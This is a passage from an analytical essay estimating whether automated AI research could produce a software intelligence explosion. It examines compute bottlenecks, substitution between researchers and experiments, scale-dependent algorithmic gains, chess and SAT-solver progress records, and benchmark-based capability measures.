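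Some research compute now does the work of labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 2024 budget counts chips as equipment and people as labour, but a chip that runs an automated programmer should count as labour. A fully automated company with Cobb-Douglas research input would do best to give a fraction ε of its research chips to experiments and the rest to AI researchers, so a company could provide a new estimate of ε by publishing that split. The split can't be calculated from a 100-fold increase without knowing the starting share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running models for research.

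### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The calculations so far use Cobb-Douglas, which assumes that enough extra researchers can always make up for experiments lost to a shortage of compute, though each further loss takes more researchers to offset. This assumption may be far too optimistic, or too pessimistic. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

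Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a much larger number of researchers can make progress with relatively few experiments, perhaps by thinking harder about each one. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and beyond some point additional researchers contribute almost nothing. The table shows how much research input rises when labour grows 900-fold and experiment compute stays fixed, if the elasticity of research input with respect to compute is initially two thirds. The 900-fold increase is the jump at automation in Davidson and Houlden's model.

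| σ | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 1 | 9.7-fold |
| 2.58 | about 160-fold |

With σ at 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would raise research input by only half.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show that the condition for an explosion also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion needs only λ/β above 1. The compute share doesn't matter in that case, so a λ/β from a narrow field could carry over directly. If σ equals 1, the labour-only r has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion needs a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. An explosion could then happen even with a fixed human workforce, which they consider fairly implausible, and Stockfish's β is positive, at 0.476. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether σ is above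 or below 1 before asking what r is in chess or SAT solving.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how readily AI companies substitute compute for researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute use, and filled the gaps with job advertisements and some guesswork. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. For each 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58% (standard error 0.34), which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

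But testing whether an idea works on frontier models requires experiments near frontier scale, and a given amount of computing is enough for fewer of them as the frontier moves. So Whitfill and Wu ran a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute. Frontier training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. If companies could easily replace experiments with people, they should have shifted towards people. They didn't, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

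The second version makes more sense as a description of frontier research, but the data can hardly support it. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments was constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so the estimate reflects only how headcount moved with relative prices after allowing for the size of training runs. It contains no independent information about experiments. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed much.

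The evidence that compute and researchers are substitutes is also shaky. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate of σ from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, just below 1. At that value, and with a starting compute share of two thirds, adding researchers without more compute could raise research input at most about thirtyfold.

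Whitfill and Wu later wrote a review with Cunningham and colleagues that calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute their research teams get, possibly using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, and both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question out of its model but warns that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour. Its estimate of 1.07 for recent AI therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

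### Narrow fields that also run on computing power

Performance in narrow fields has risen with computing power, which might seem to conflict with how little computing their experiments need compared with those at the frontier. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and found that computing power explains between 49% (Go) and 94% (three-day weather forecasts) of the variation in performance. In chess it explains 88%, based on 31 programs written between 1957 and 2019, and a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 Elo points.

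An 88% share for compute in chess doesn't mean that ε is 0.88 there, because Thompson and colleagues mostly counted the computing power that a system uses when it runs, such as the number of positions a chess program examines per second. A program on a faster machine looks further ahead and plays better without any new research. Software efficiency excludes this gain because it holds performance fixed. Developers also use computing to test their ideas, and a field could need a lot of computing for one purpose and little for the other.

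The percentages are also a poor guide to what caused the gains, because faster machines and better algorithms arrived together. A regression that includes only computing power attributes the gains from both to computing power. Dividing software growth by researcher growth is the same mistake with a different input left out. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for the overlap by saying that the contribution of computing power includes the algorithms needed to use it. They also cite a calculation that a modern chess program on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat him, so better algorithms evidently contributed much more than the remaining 12% suggests.

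Their chess data raise a different problem for the narrow-domain estimates. A gain of 242 Elo points for ten times the computing power is about 73 points per doubling, whereas Erdil and colleagues counted 99 points as one doubling when they converted Stockfish's Elo gains into efficiency gains. If 73 were the right conversion, each Elo gain would represent more doublings, and r would rise in proportion from 0.825 to about 1.12, crossing the threshold of 1 without any change in the chess results. The 73-point figure comes from comparing very different programs over six decades, so it isn't a better conversion for modern Stockfish. But it shows that whether r for chess falls below 1 depends on how many Elo points count as a doubling of computing power, as well as on the record of research.

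Experiments in some narrow fields need a lot of computing. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware behind leading chess programs peaked around Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, while the cost in Go reached a new peak in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Go had become a machine-learning problem, and testing a new learning method requires training a system with it. The same is true of computer vision and of reinforcement learning on games. Experiments in these fields are smaller than those at a frontier company but similar in kind, so an ε from vision would probably be a better guide to language models than an ε from SAT solving.

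### Ways around scarce compute

If the number of chips is fixed and experiments are the bottleneck, automated researchers will look for ways to get more out of each chip. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson list several in their analysis for Forethought. The most natural is better software, which reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new algorithm could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale.

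Each improvement in software multiplies the experiments a chip can run, but this was also true in the past. The model can include this effect by replacing K with AK in the research input. OpenAI's effective experiment compute then grew by 1.3 + 1.1 = 2.4 a year, total research input grew by about 1.88, and λ/β falls from 0.96 to 0.58. After automation, both labour and effective compute grow with efficiency, so the whole 0.58 counts instead of a third of 0.96. The forecast stays the same because the historical record already included this benefit. With λ = 1, each doubling still takes about 64% longer than the one before.

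Reducing the compute each experiment needs would matter more if labour and compute are complements, because the supply of effective experiments would then keep pace with the supply of researchers, removing the hard limit on research input. Progress could accelerate if λ/β were above 1, but the figure of 0.58 is below that. Removing the limit also depends on how companies use the compute they save. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same chips, it can run no more experiments at frontier scale than before.

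Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, and Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers might learn to skip most large experiments. In the model with frontier experiments, extrapolating from runs a thousandth of the size is equivalent to having a thousand times as many experiments. But if that factor stays constant, it changes neither σ nor the conditions for an explosion, because researchers have had the benefit all along. Only better extrapolation would help. Going from runs a thousandth of the size to runs a millionth of the size would help as much as a thousandfold increase in chips, except for gains that exist only at large scale.

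A huge automated workforce could also choose its experiments better. It could find bugs before a run starts, design each test more carefully, stop runs as soon as the result is clear and compare every result with all the earlier ones. The gain depends on how much compute companies now waste. If one experiment in ten produces something useful, perfect selection would multiply the number of useful experiments by ten. With ε at two thirds, that would raise research input by a factor of about 4.6. This gain would be large, but researchers could make it only once. There may also be less waste than this example assumes, since Interconnects reports that most compute at top laboratories goes to fairly well-understood gains for the next model.

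Finally, researchers could move towards work that needs little computing, such as better prompts, fine-tuning (short additional training for a particular purpose) and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Eth and Davidson even consider a return to AI systems that programmers design explicitly instead of training. This shift would lower ε itself, and budgets from 2024 can't show how far it could go. But researchers would have to give up some of the most productive research of the past decade, and progress in the remaining areas might run out sooner.

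After weighing these possibilities, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed. OpenAI's growth rates and an ε of two thirds imply dividing an estimate based on researcher counts by about four rather than two, which would give a range of 0.25 to 1. Halving is justified only if the workarounds improve faster after automation than they did while human researchers were developing them.

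## Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments can't reveal improvements that work only at large scale. If frontier research has depended on such improvements, they also distort estimates of r, because forecasters credit researchers with some progress that came from buying more chips.

Suppose a new training method halves the compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. The improvement is scale-independent if it does this whether the model trains on one chip or 100,000. A scale-dependent improvement might save nothing on one chip, half the compute on a thousand chips and 90% on 100,000. Its measured value keeps rising as a company buys more chips, even without further research.

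Benchmarks with fixed problems mostly measure improvements that don't depend on scale. Stockfish's developers test changes under fixed time limits, so they would reject an idea that helps only when the program has a thousand times longer to think. But a frontier AI company trains with several times more compute each year, so an idea that needs more chips than the company has today may become useful in two years.

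### Accounting for a 22,000-fold gain

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues used data from hundreds of published language models to estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions produced this gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component at a time. In a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped each modern component for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text). Moving the step that normalises the network's internal signals reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, the largest reduction from any single component. The AdamW optimiser reduced it by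 a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, and a newer way of encoding word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard language network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the Transformer, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. They compare measuring the gains separately to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

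Published estimates for changes that the researchers could not easily test add less than another factor of 10. The estimates are about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, up to 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. Together with the tested changes, these explain a roughly 76-fold improvement, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

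Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, but 29 times as much to reach 2.5. (Both losses exclude the part that no model could remove.) The gap grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Over the range they tested, loss fits the curve

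L = AC^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α is about 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer with older components. To match such a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The gap between them is therefore proportional to C^0.33, so it roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. If the exponents were equal, the gap would be the same at every size.

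Extended to 2023 compute, these curves give a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. Another scale-dependent change, correcting the balance between model size and training data, multiplies that gain by 3.7. All other changes multiply it by a further 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

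The scale-dependent share could be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues treat the twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models as the same at every size, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at about the scale of 2023 models. Using that figure would raise the total gain to almost 12,000-fold and the scale-dependent share to about 97%.

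The weak point is the extrapolation from small models. The largest Transformer had about 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI objects that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude of compute beyond the data, and the pattern may change with scale. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curve still has to match the measured loss at small scale. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them as thoroughly as Transformers.

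The reconstructed total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000, but this is weak support for the reconstruction because the 22,000 is itself doubtful. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for a bias in the historical data could lower that figure by about a factor of ten, which would put it below the reconstructed total. The experiments are better evidence that the gap grows with scale than of how large it became.

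### Choosing what to compare with

Scale-dependent improvements also make the measured rate of progress depend on which older algorithm is used for comparison. A company might train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, using more compute each year but never changing the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because the gap widens with compute. Every model would be twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so efficiency wouldn't grow relative to that baseline.

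Both measurements are correct, but they give different values of r. If the company's research input grew by 0.5 a year in natural-log terms, the shortcut would give an r of about 1 relative to the LSTM and 0 relative to the Transformer, even though the company has discovered nothing in either case.

For a takeoff with fixed chips, the sensible baseline for measuring further algorithmic progress is the best algorithm available when automation begins, run on the chips available then. Gains measured against an LSTM could keep growing for years without letting an automated company run one more researcher.

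### Old and new chess engines

Chess programs have also had to adapt to faster machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) proposed measuring this adaptation with two matches. In the first, an old engine plays on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the experimenter gives the old engine more compute until it catches up.

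The first match shows how much better the new software is at the old task, though it may understate progress if developers stopped caring about slow machines. The second includes the same improvement plus any adaptation to faster hardware. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware, so the software is 100 times better by the first measure and 10,000 times better by the second.

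In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, LessWrong contributor hippke (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. When Stockfish 13's compute was reduced instead, it equalled Stockfish 3 with about a thirtieth of the compute, although this result came from only ten games. The similarity of the two ratios suggests that little of Stockfish's progress in those eight years was adaptation to bigger computers.

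The two measures diverge over a longer period. Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, had to examine 800 times as many positions per move to play about as well as Stockfish 13. That ratio applies at Rebel's level of play. When both engines ran on a modern machine, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which put it 941 Elo points behind.

To close that gap with hardware alone, Rebel would need about 11,000 times more compute if each doubling added 70 points, a common rule of thumb among chess programmers. It would probably need far more. By hippke's estimate, about 200 times more compute than it had in the 1990s raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, or about 36 per doubling. At that rate, Rebel would need tens of millions of times more compute. The two programs' compute requirements therefore differ 800-fold at one level of play and at least 10,000-fold at the other.

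These matches also provide a check on the Elo conversion used to calculate r for chess. In Stockfish's own tests, version 13 was 631 Elo points stronger than version 3, which equals 6.4 doublings at 99 points each. The direct match gave a factor of 32, or 5 doublings. If the same discrepancy applies to the whole record, r for chess falls from 0.825 to about 0.65.

The conversion between Elo gains and compute varies with search speed, however. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine. The first four halvings, starting from 17.5 million positions per move, lowered its rating by 97 Elo points in total. The last halving, from about 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 335. A 100-point improvement is therefore equivalent to about four doublings of compute at the fastest setting and less than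 a third of one at the slowest. Engines that use neural networks also scale down to slow hardware less well than conventional ones, according to *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), so even in chess some good ideas became useful only once hardware improved.

### What this does to r when chips are fixed

Computer vision gives a rough idea of how much difference this makes. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. The vision value of r uses a doubling time of 9 months, from a statistical model of many networks at different levels of performance and compute.

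If the whole difference came from growing scale, r at a fixed level of capability would be 9/16 of the published 1.44, or 0.81. This reduction is probably too large. Few researchers after 2012 were trying to match AlexNet with as little compute as possible, so the 16-month figure may miss progress they could easily have made. The two estimates also use different methods.

For language models, the 88% overstates the share of progress that would have disappeared without more chips. Transformers already gave about a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced them. Only the rise from 77-fold to 352-fold, about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, came purely from using the same invention on more chips. The rest took research, even though its value depended on having enough compute.

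The size of the correction therefore depends on the level at which compute is held fixed. The table compares efficiency doubling times in months. Forethought holds compute at 10^18 operations per training run and uses gains from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which are somewhat larger than those in the later version. The last two rows use the later version. The first of these holds compute at its 2017 level. The second values Transformers at 2017 compute and the remaining changes at 2023 compute, which comes closer to measuring the value of each discovery when researchers made it.

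| Record | With growing scale | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, matching AlexNet | 9 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Language models, compute fixed at 10^18 operations | 7 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Language models, compute fixed at its 2017 level | 11 | 17 | 0.65 |
| Language models, gains valued near their discovery | 11 | 14 | 0.81 |

The last row best matches a software intelligence explosion, in which researchers look for new algorithms and immediately use them on the chips they already have. It suggests reducing r by about a fifth, while the other rows suggest a third to almost a half. Applying the full range to the OpenAI figures lowers λ/β from 0.96 to between 0.5 and 0.8, and the labour-only r from 0.32 to between 0.17 and 0.26. This reduction is in addition to the correction for experiment compute, because that correction covers the chips used to test ideas, not those used to train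 the resulting models.

The chess value needs little or no such reduction, since Stockfish's record comes from tests at set speeds. Correcting only the vision value lowers it from 1.44 to between 0.81 and 1.17, much closer to the 0.825 for chess. At least some of the apparent difference between the two fields may therefore reflect the growth of computing power in vision.

Forethought points out that the correction could also be upward. Perhaps each new scale makes a different set of algorithms useful. An automated company with far more compute than any earlier one might then find many improvements that nobody could have used before, and past rates would understate its progress. This is possible, but it would make the historical record a poor guide in general, and it gives little reason to pick a particular higher value of r.

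A fixed supply of chips would also make some improvements harder to find. At the smallest scale in the Gundlach experiments, a modern Transformer's total advantage over an LSTM was about eightfold, and a good idea with a smaller advantage could easily look like noise. An automated company could still test at today's largest scale, but it couldn't find out which of its rejected ideas would have worked at a larger one.

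### Evidence that small-scale gains hold up

The best evidence against a large correction comes from comparing models that used about the same training compute. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From these and other GPT models, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year, doubling every 5 to 12 months. Estimates that include growing scale show about the same rate. Epoch AI also says that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

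Some of this may still come from scale. Companies can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI notes that the usual counts of training compute leave out the large model. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could keep using this method, but its largest models would stop growing.

Many small improvements also carry over to larger models. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a Transformer with newer components scaled almost exactly like one with older components, so the newer components' combined gain stayed roughly constant. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reports that the optimiser Muon, which had early success in training small models, was starting to displace AdamW. In an older example from chess, Stockfish's developers do most of their testing in games of about 30 seconds, yet the engine has won a leading competition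 with games of up to 90 minutes.

If better data drives most progress, as Millidge argues, experiments on architectures miss the main source of gains. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training each of seven yearly model designs on each of seven public datasets, all from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year between the 2019 pair of design and data and the newest pair, doubling about every 18 months at this small scale.

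This is real progress with compute held fixed, but it is much slower than the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated across all scales. Patel and Han think their runs were too small to show many of the gains from model design. But their gains from data may shrink at larger scale, because small models need carefully selected data, while large ones can benefit from bigger, messier datasets. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helps less as compute rises, until no filtering works best.

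Data work might suit automated researchers particularly well. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements came from the kind of work these researchers could do simply by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If those tests predict what works in large models, a fixed supply of chips would slow an automated company less than the Transformer example suggests.

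The successes are a biased sample, though. Muon and the newer Transformer components are well known because they survived larger tests, and hardly anyone writes about the ideas that failed. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale but didn't work at large scale. A company also pays for those failures, so r depends on the share of small-scale gains that survive, which we can't estimate from the surviving ideas or the chess record.

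## New abilities against efficiency on a fixed task

Even an efficiency gain that holds at full scale helps an automated company only if it brings more or better research labour. Some of the outputs measured in the five narrow-domain records are only loosely connected to labour.

| Field | What falls as the field improves | What a similar gain would give an automated company |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | computing power needed to play at a given strength | more copies on the same chips |
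| SAT solving | time to solve a given problem | more copies on the same chips |
| Linear programming | time to solve a given problem | more copies on the same chips |
| Computer vision | computing power needed to train a network to a given accuracy | cheaper training, or a more capable model |
| Reinforcement learning | number of trials needed to learn a task | less practice for new models, with an unclear saving in computing power |

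The first three outputs fit the feedback loop best, because they all measure resources a program uses when it runs. But research on solvers and chess engines has little in common with research on language models. Vision and reinforcement learning are closer to language models, but their records are about training. The vision figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), who compared over a hundred image-recognition models in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*.

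Reducing the compute needed to train a model usually reduces the compute needed to run it, though not always by as much. A fourfold saving in training compute could come from a model half the size that reads half as much text, which takes about half as much compute to run, or from a model a quarter of the size that reads the same amount, which takes a quarter as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses this range, so each doubling of training efficiency brings between half a doubling and one doubling of copies. If we count only the extra copies, the vision value of 1.44 becomes a range of 0.72 to 1.44.

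Other techniques reduce the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it. Engineers can remove parameters from a trained model, store its numbers less precisely, reuse earlier calculations or send easy tasks to smaller models. A record of training efficiency omits these savings, so a value of r based on one may be too low.

A better SAT solver gives the same answers sooner, while a better language model can do work that its predecessor couldn't do at all. A faster solver can also finish some problems that used to be hopeless in practice, and Erdil and colleagues note that solvers have sped up much more on some kinds of SAT problem than on others, but the old solver would eventually finish those problems too. In contrast, Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

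A change that gives a model a new ability can lower its score on a fixed task. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long context windows, which let a model work with long documents. The original Transformer could handle long texts in principle, but it needed so much memory that the chips were idle almost all the time. A 2019 change to its attention mechanism made long texts practical but slightly worsened results at any given length. Later designs recovered most of the loss. If language-model developers had, like Stockfish's developers, accepted only changes that won under the existing test conditions, they would have rejected the 2019 change.

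### Converting ability into extra copies

Takeoff models need a single number for software, so modellers express greater ability as an equivalent number of extra copies of the AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

Let κ be the number of doublings of research labour that one doubling of training efficiency brings. With a fixed stock of chips, labour grows in proportion to A^κ, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

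A^(κλ(1−ε) − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if κ times the labour-only r is above 1. If better training only reduced the compute needed to run copies, κ would be between 0.5 and 1. A company can instead keep its training budget and get a more capable model, and presumably will when that helps research more. Counting ability raises r because companies have this option. Davidson and Houlden cite toy machine-learning experiments that suggest a κ of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5.

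Experiments with board games can produce such an exchange rate. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play Hex and found a simple trade-off between the compute used in training and the compute used during play. A program with less training can make up for it by searching longer before each move. Search has the easier task, because it has to solve only the current position, whereas training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet.

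The results also suggest that each Hex program behaves as if it had a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning. If so, a program with twice its opponent's compute should win two games in three, and so should two copies that pool their strategies against one. Giving one program more compute and running more copies would then be interchangeable. But Hex has very simple rules, and a weak program can always play a legal move, whereas in research a weak system may have no useful idea to contribute, however many copies of it are running.

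Evidence from human productivity comes from real work, but it covers only the range of human ability. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average achieves as much as three average researchers working in parallel, and tripling the staff makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If a modeller assumes that each further standard deviation has the same effect, a researcher six standard deviations above average is equivalent to 729 average researchers and makes progress about 11 times as fast.

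Quite possibly, 729 average researchers could never do what one such person does. Davidson accepts this, and also accepts that adding literal copies would stop helping well below the numbers the model reaches. The defence is that these two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel. Most of the "copies" in the later stages stand for greater ability, so the model really requires greater ability to keep helping at a steady rate.

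That is a demanding requirement over a long takeoff. Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) might give a company 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. If κ is 2, the whole gain has to be worth a trillionfold increase in copies. The extra copies contribute a factor of 1,000, and the extra speed contributes about another factor of 10 if λ is 0.6 and applies to the number of copies but not to their speed. Greater ability would have to supply the remaining factor of 100 million.

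Studies of differences between human workers can't support a number that large. The true effect might be bigger, since an AI more capable than any person may easily make some discoveries that people found nearly impossible. The conversion is more believable for the first few doublings after automation, when the new systems are only somewhat better than the researchers they replace.

### Measuring general ability

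Ho and Whitfill suggest that measuring research output as intelligence could also lower r, because if intelligence has grown more slowly than effective compute, the same research effort has produced fewer doublings. They acknowledge that greater intelligence might be extremely valuable for research, which would raise r, and that there is very little data on how the two compare.

Chess has Elo for measuring ability, but no single test works for language models over many years. A hard test can't separate two early models that both score zero, and an easy one can't separate two recent models that both score nearly full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by linking tests through the models that had taken several of them. They assume that a model's score on a test is

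score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α says how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 166.

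The index needs to be converted before it can replace efficiency in the Jones model. Erdil and colleagues explain that the model suits a quantity that eventually grows exponentially when research input does, and that the logarithm or exponential of a series sometimes fits that description better than the series itself. The index has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year, so a modeller has to turn points into a quantity that grows exponentially, and the choice of conversion changes r.

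One candidate is the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), and that multiplying training compute by e raises C by 0.168 on average. These figures imply that doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by only about 54%, or 0.62 doublings. The value of r for task length would therefore be 0.62 times the value for training efficiency.

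This supports Ho and Whitfill's suspicion, but it doesn't make an explosion less likely, because the threshold changes too. If a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of research labour, a doubling of task length must be equivalent to about 3.2. This exactly offsets the lower r, so it would be a mistake to compare the r for task length with the usual threshold of 1. The evidence would count against an explosion only if it showed that more capable models add little to research, which neither the index nor the time horizon measures.

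A single number also leaves out differences that matter for research. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software-engineering version, behind the 167 scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A highly specialised model can score poorly overall but be very good in its specialty. Stockfish's Elo rating avoids this problem because it measures only how well the engine plays chess.

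### What the index implies for r

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to estimate how fast efficiency improves. They first measured how much capability comes from compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. They then subtracted this contribution from the capability of the best models, excluding those trained on the outputs of a larger model. With compute held fixed, capability rose by about 0.3 units a year, so the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

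The range around that figure is very wide. The central estimates are fivefold and fourfold for the first two Llama families and twentyfold for the third, and Ho and colleagues couldn't identify why the third is higher. When the uncertainty within each family is included, the annual gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold. The estimates also depend on the assumption that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In a February 2026 analysis that included post-training, Epoch AI put the central estimate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

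These rates are faster than the threefold annual gain used in the OpenAI calculation, where the labour-only r was 0.32. Epoch AI says that moving from threefold to tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold. In the steady-state formula, this change only about doubles them, because r depends on the logarithm of the annual gain. The table shows κ times the labour-only r, again with OpenAI's input growth and an ε of two thirds. Progress accelerates where this product is above 1.

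| Doublings of labour per doubling of training efficiency (κ) | Threefold annual gain | Sixfold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (copies only, lower end) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 1 (copies only, upper end) | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 1.7 (toy experiments) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 (human productivity) | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.67 |

Better ability is the first consideration that can lift the OpenAI figure back above the threshold, but only if software progress is also fast. At the sixfold rate, κ has to be at least 1.9. If part of the measured gain came from running the same algorithms on more chips, the required κ rises to between 2.4 and 3.6. The sixfold and tenfold rates already include some of the gain from post-training, so adding a full separate bonus for it would count that part twice.

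A κ of about 1 is the natural choice for chess and SAT solving, since those records already measure running costs. The records provide no evidence about how much more a better researcher is worth than a cheaper one.

### Data and post-training

Much of the progress in general ability comes from sources that SAT solvers and older chess engines lack. A solver doesn't learn from examples, so nobody can improve it by writing better ones. Vision models do learn from examples, but the record of their progress is on ImageNet, a fixed collection of labelled images. Language-model developers constantly change what their models learn from, and then train them further to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems.

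Epoch AI lists estimates of 5- to 30-fold gains from typical individual post-training techniques, and of roughly tenfold gains for the early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. It has found no reliable yearly rate of gain, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training. Patel and Han say that the future of pretraining alone isn't the most important question for AI progress, because so much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

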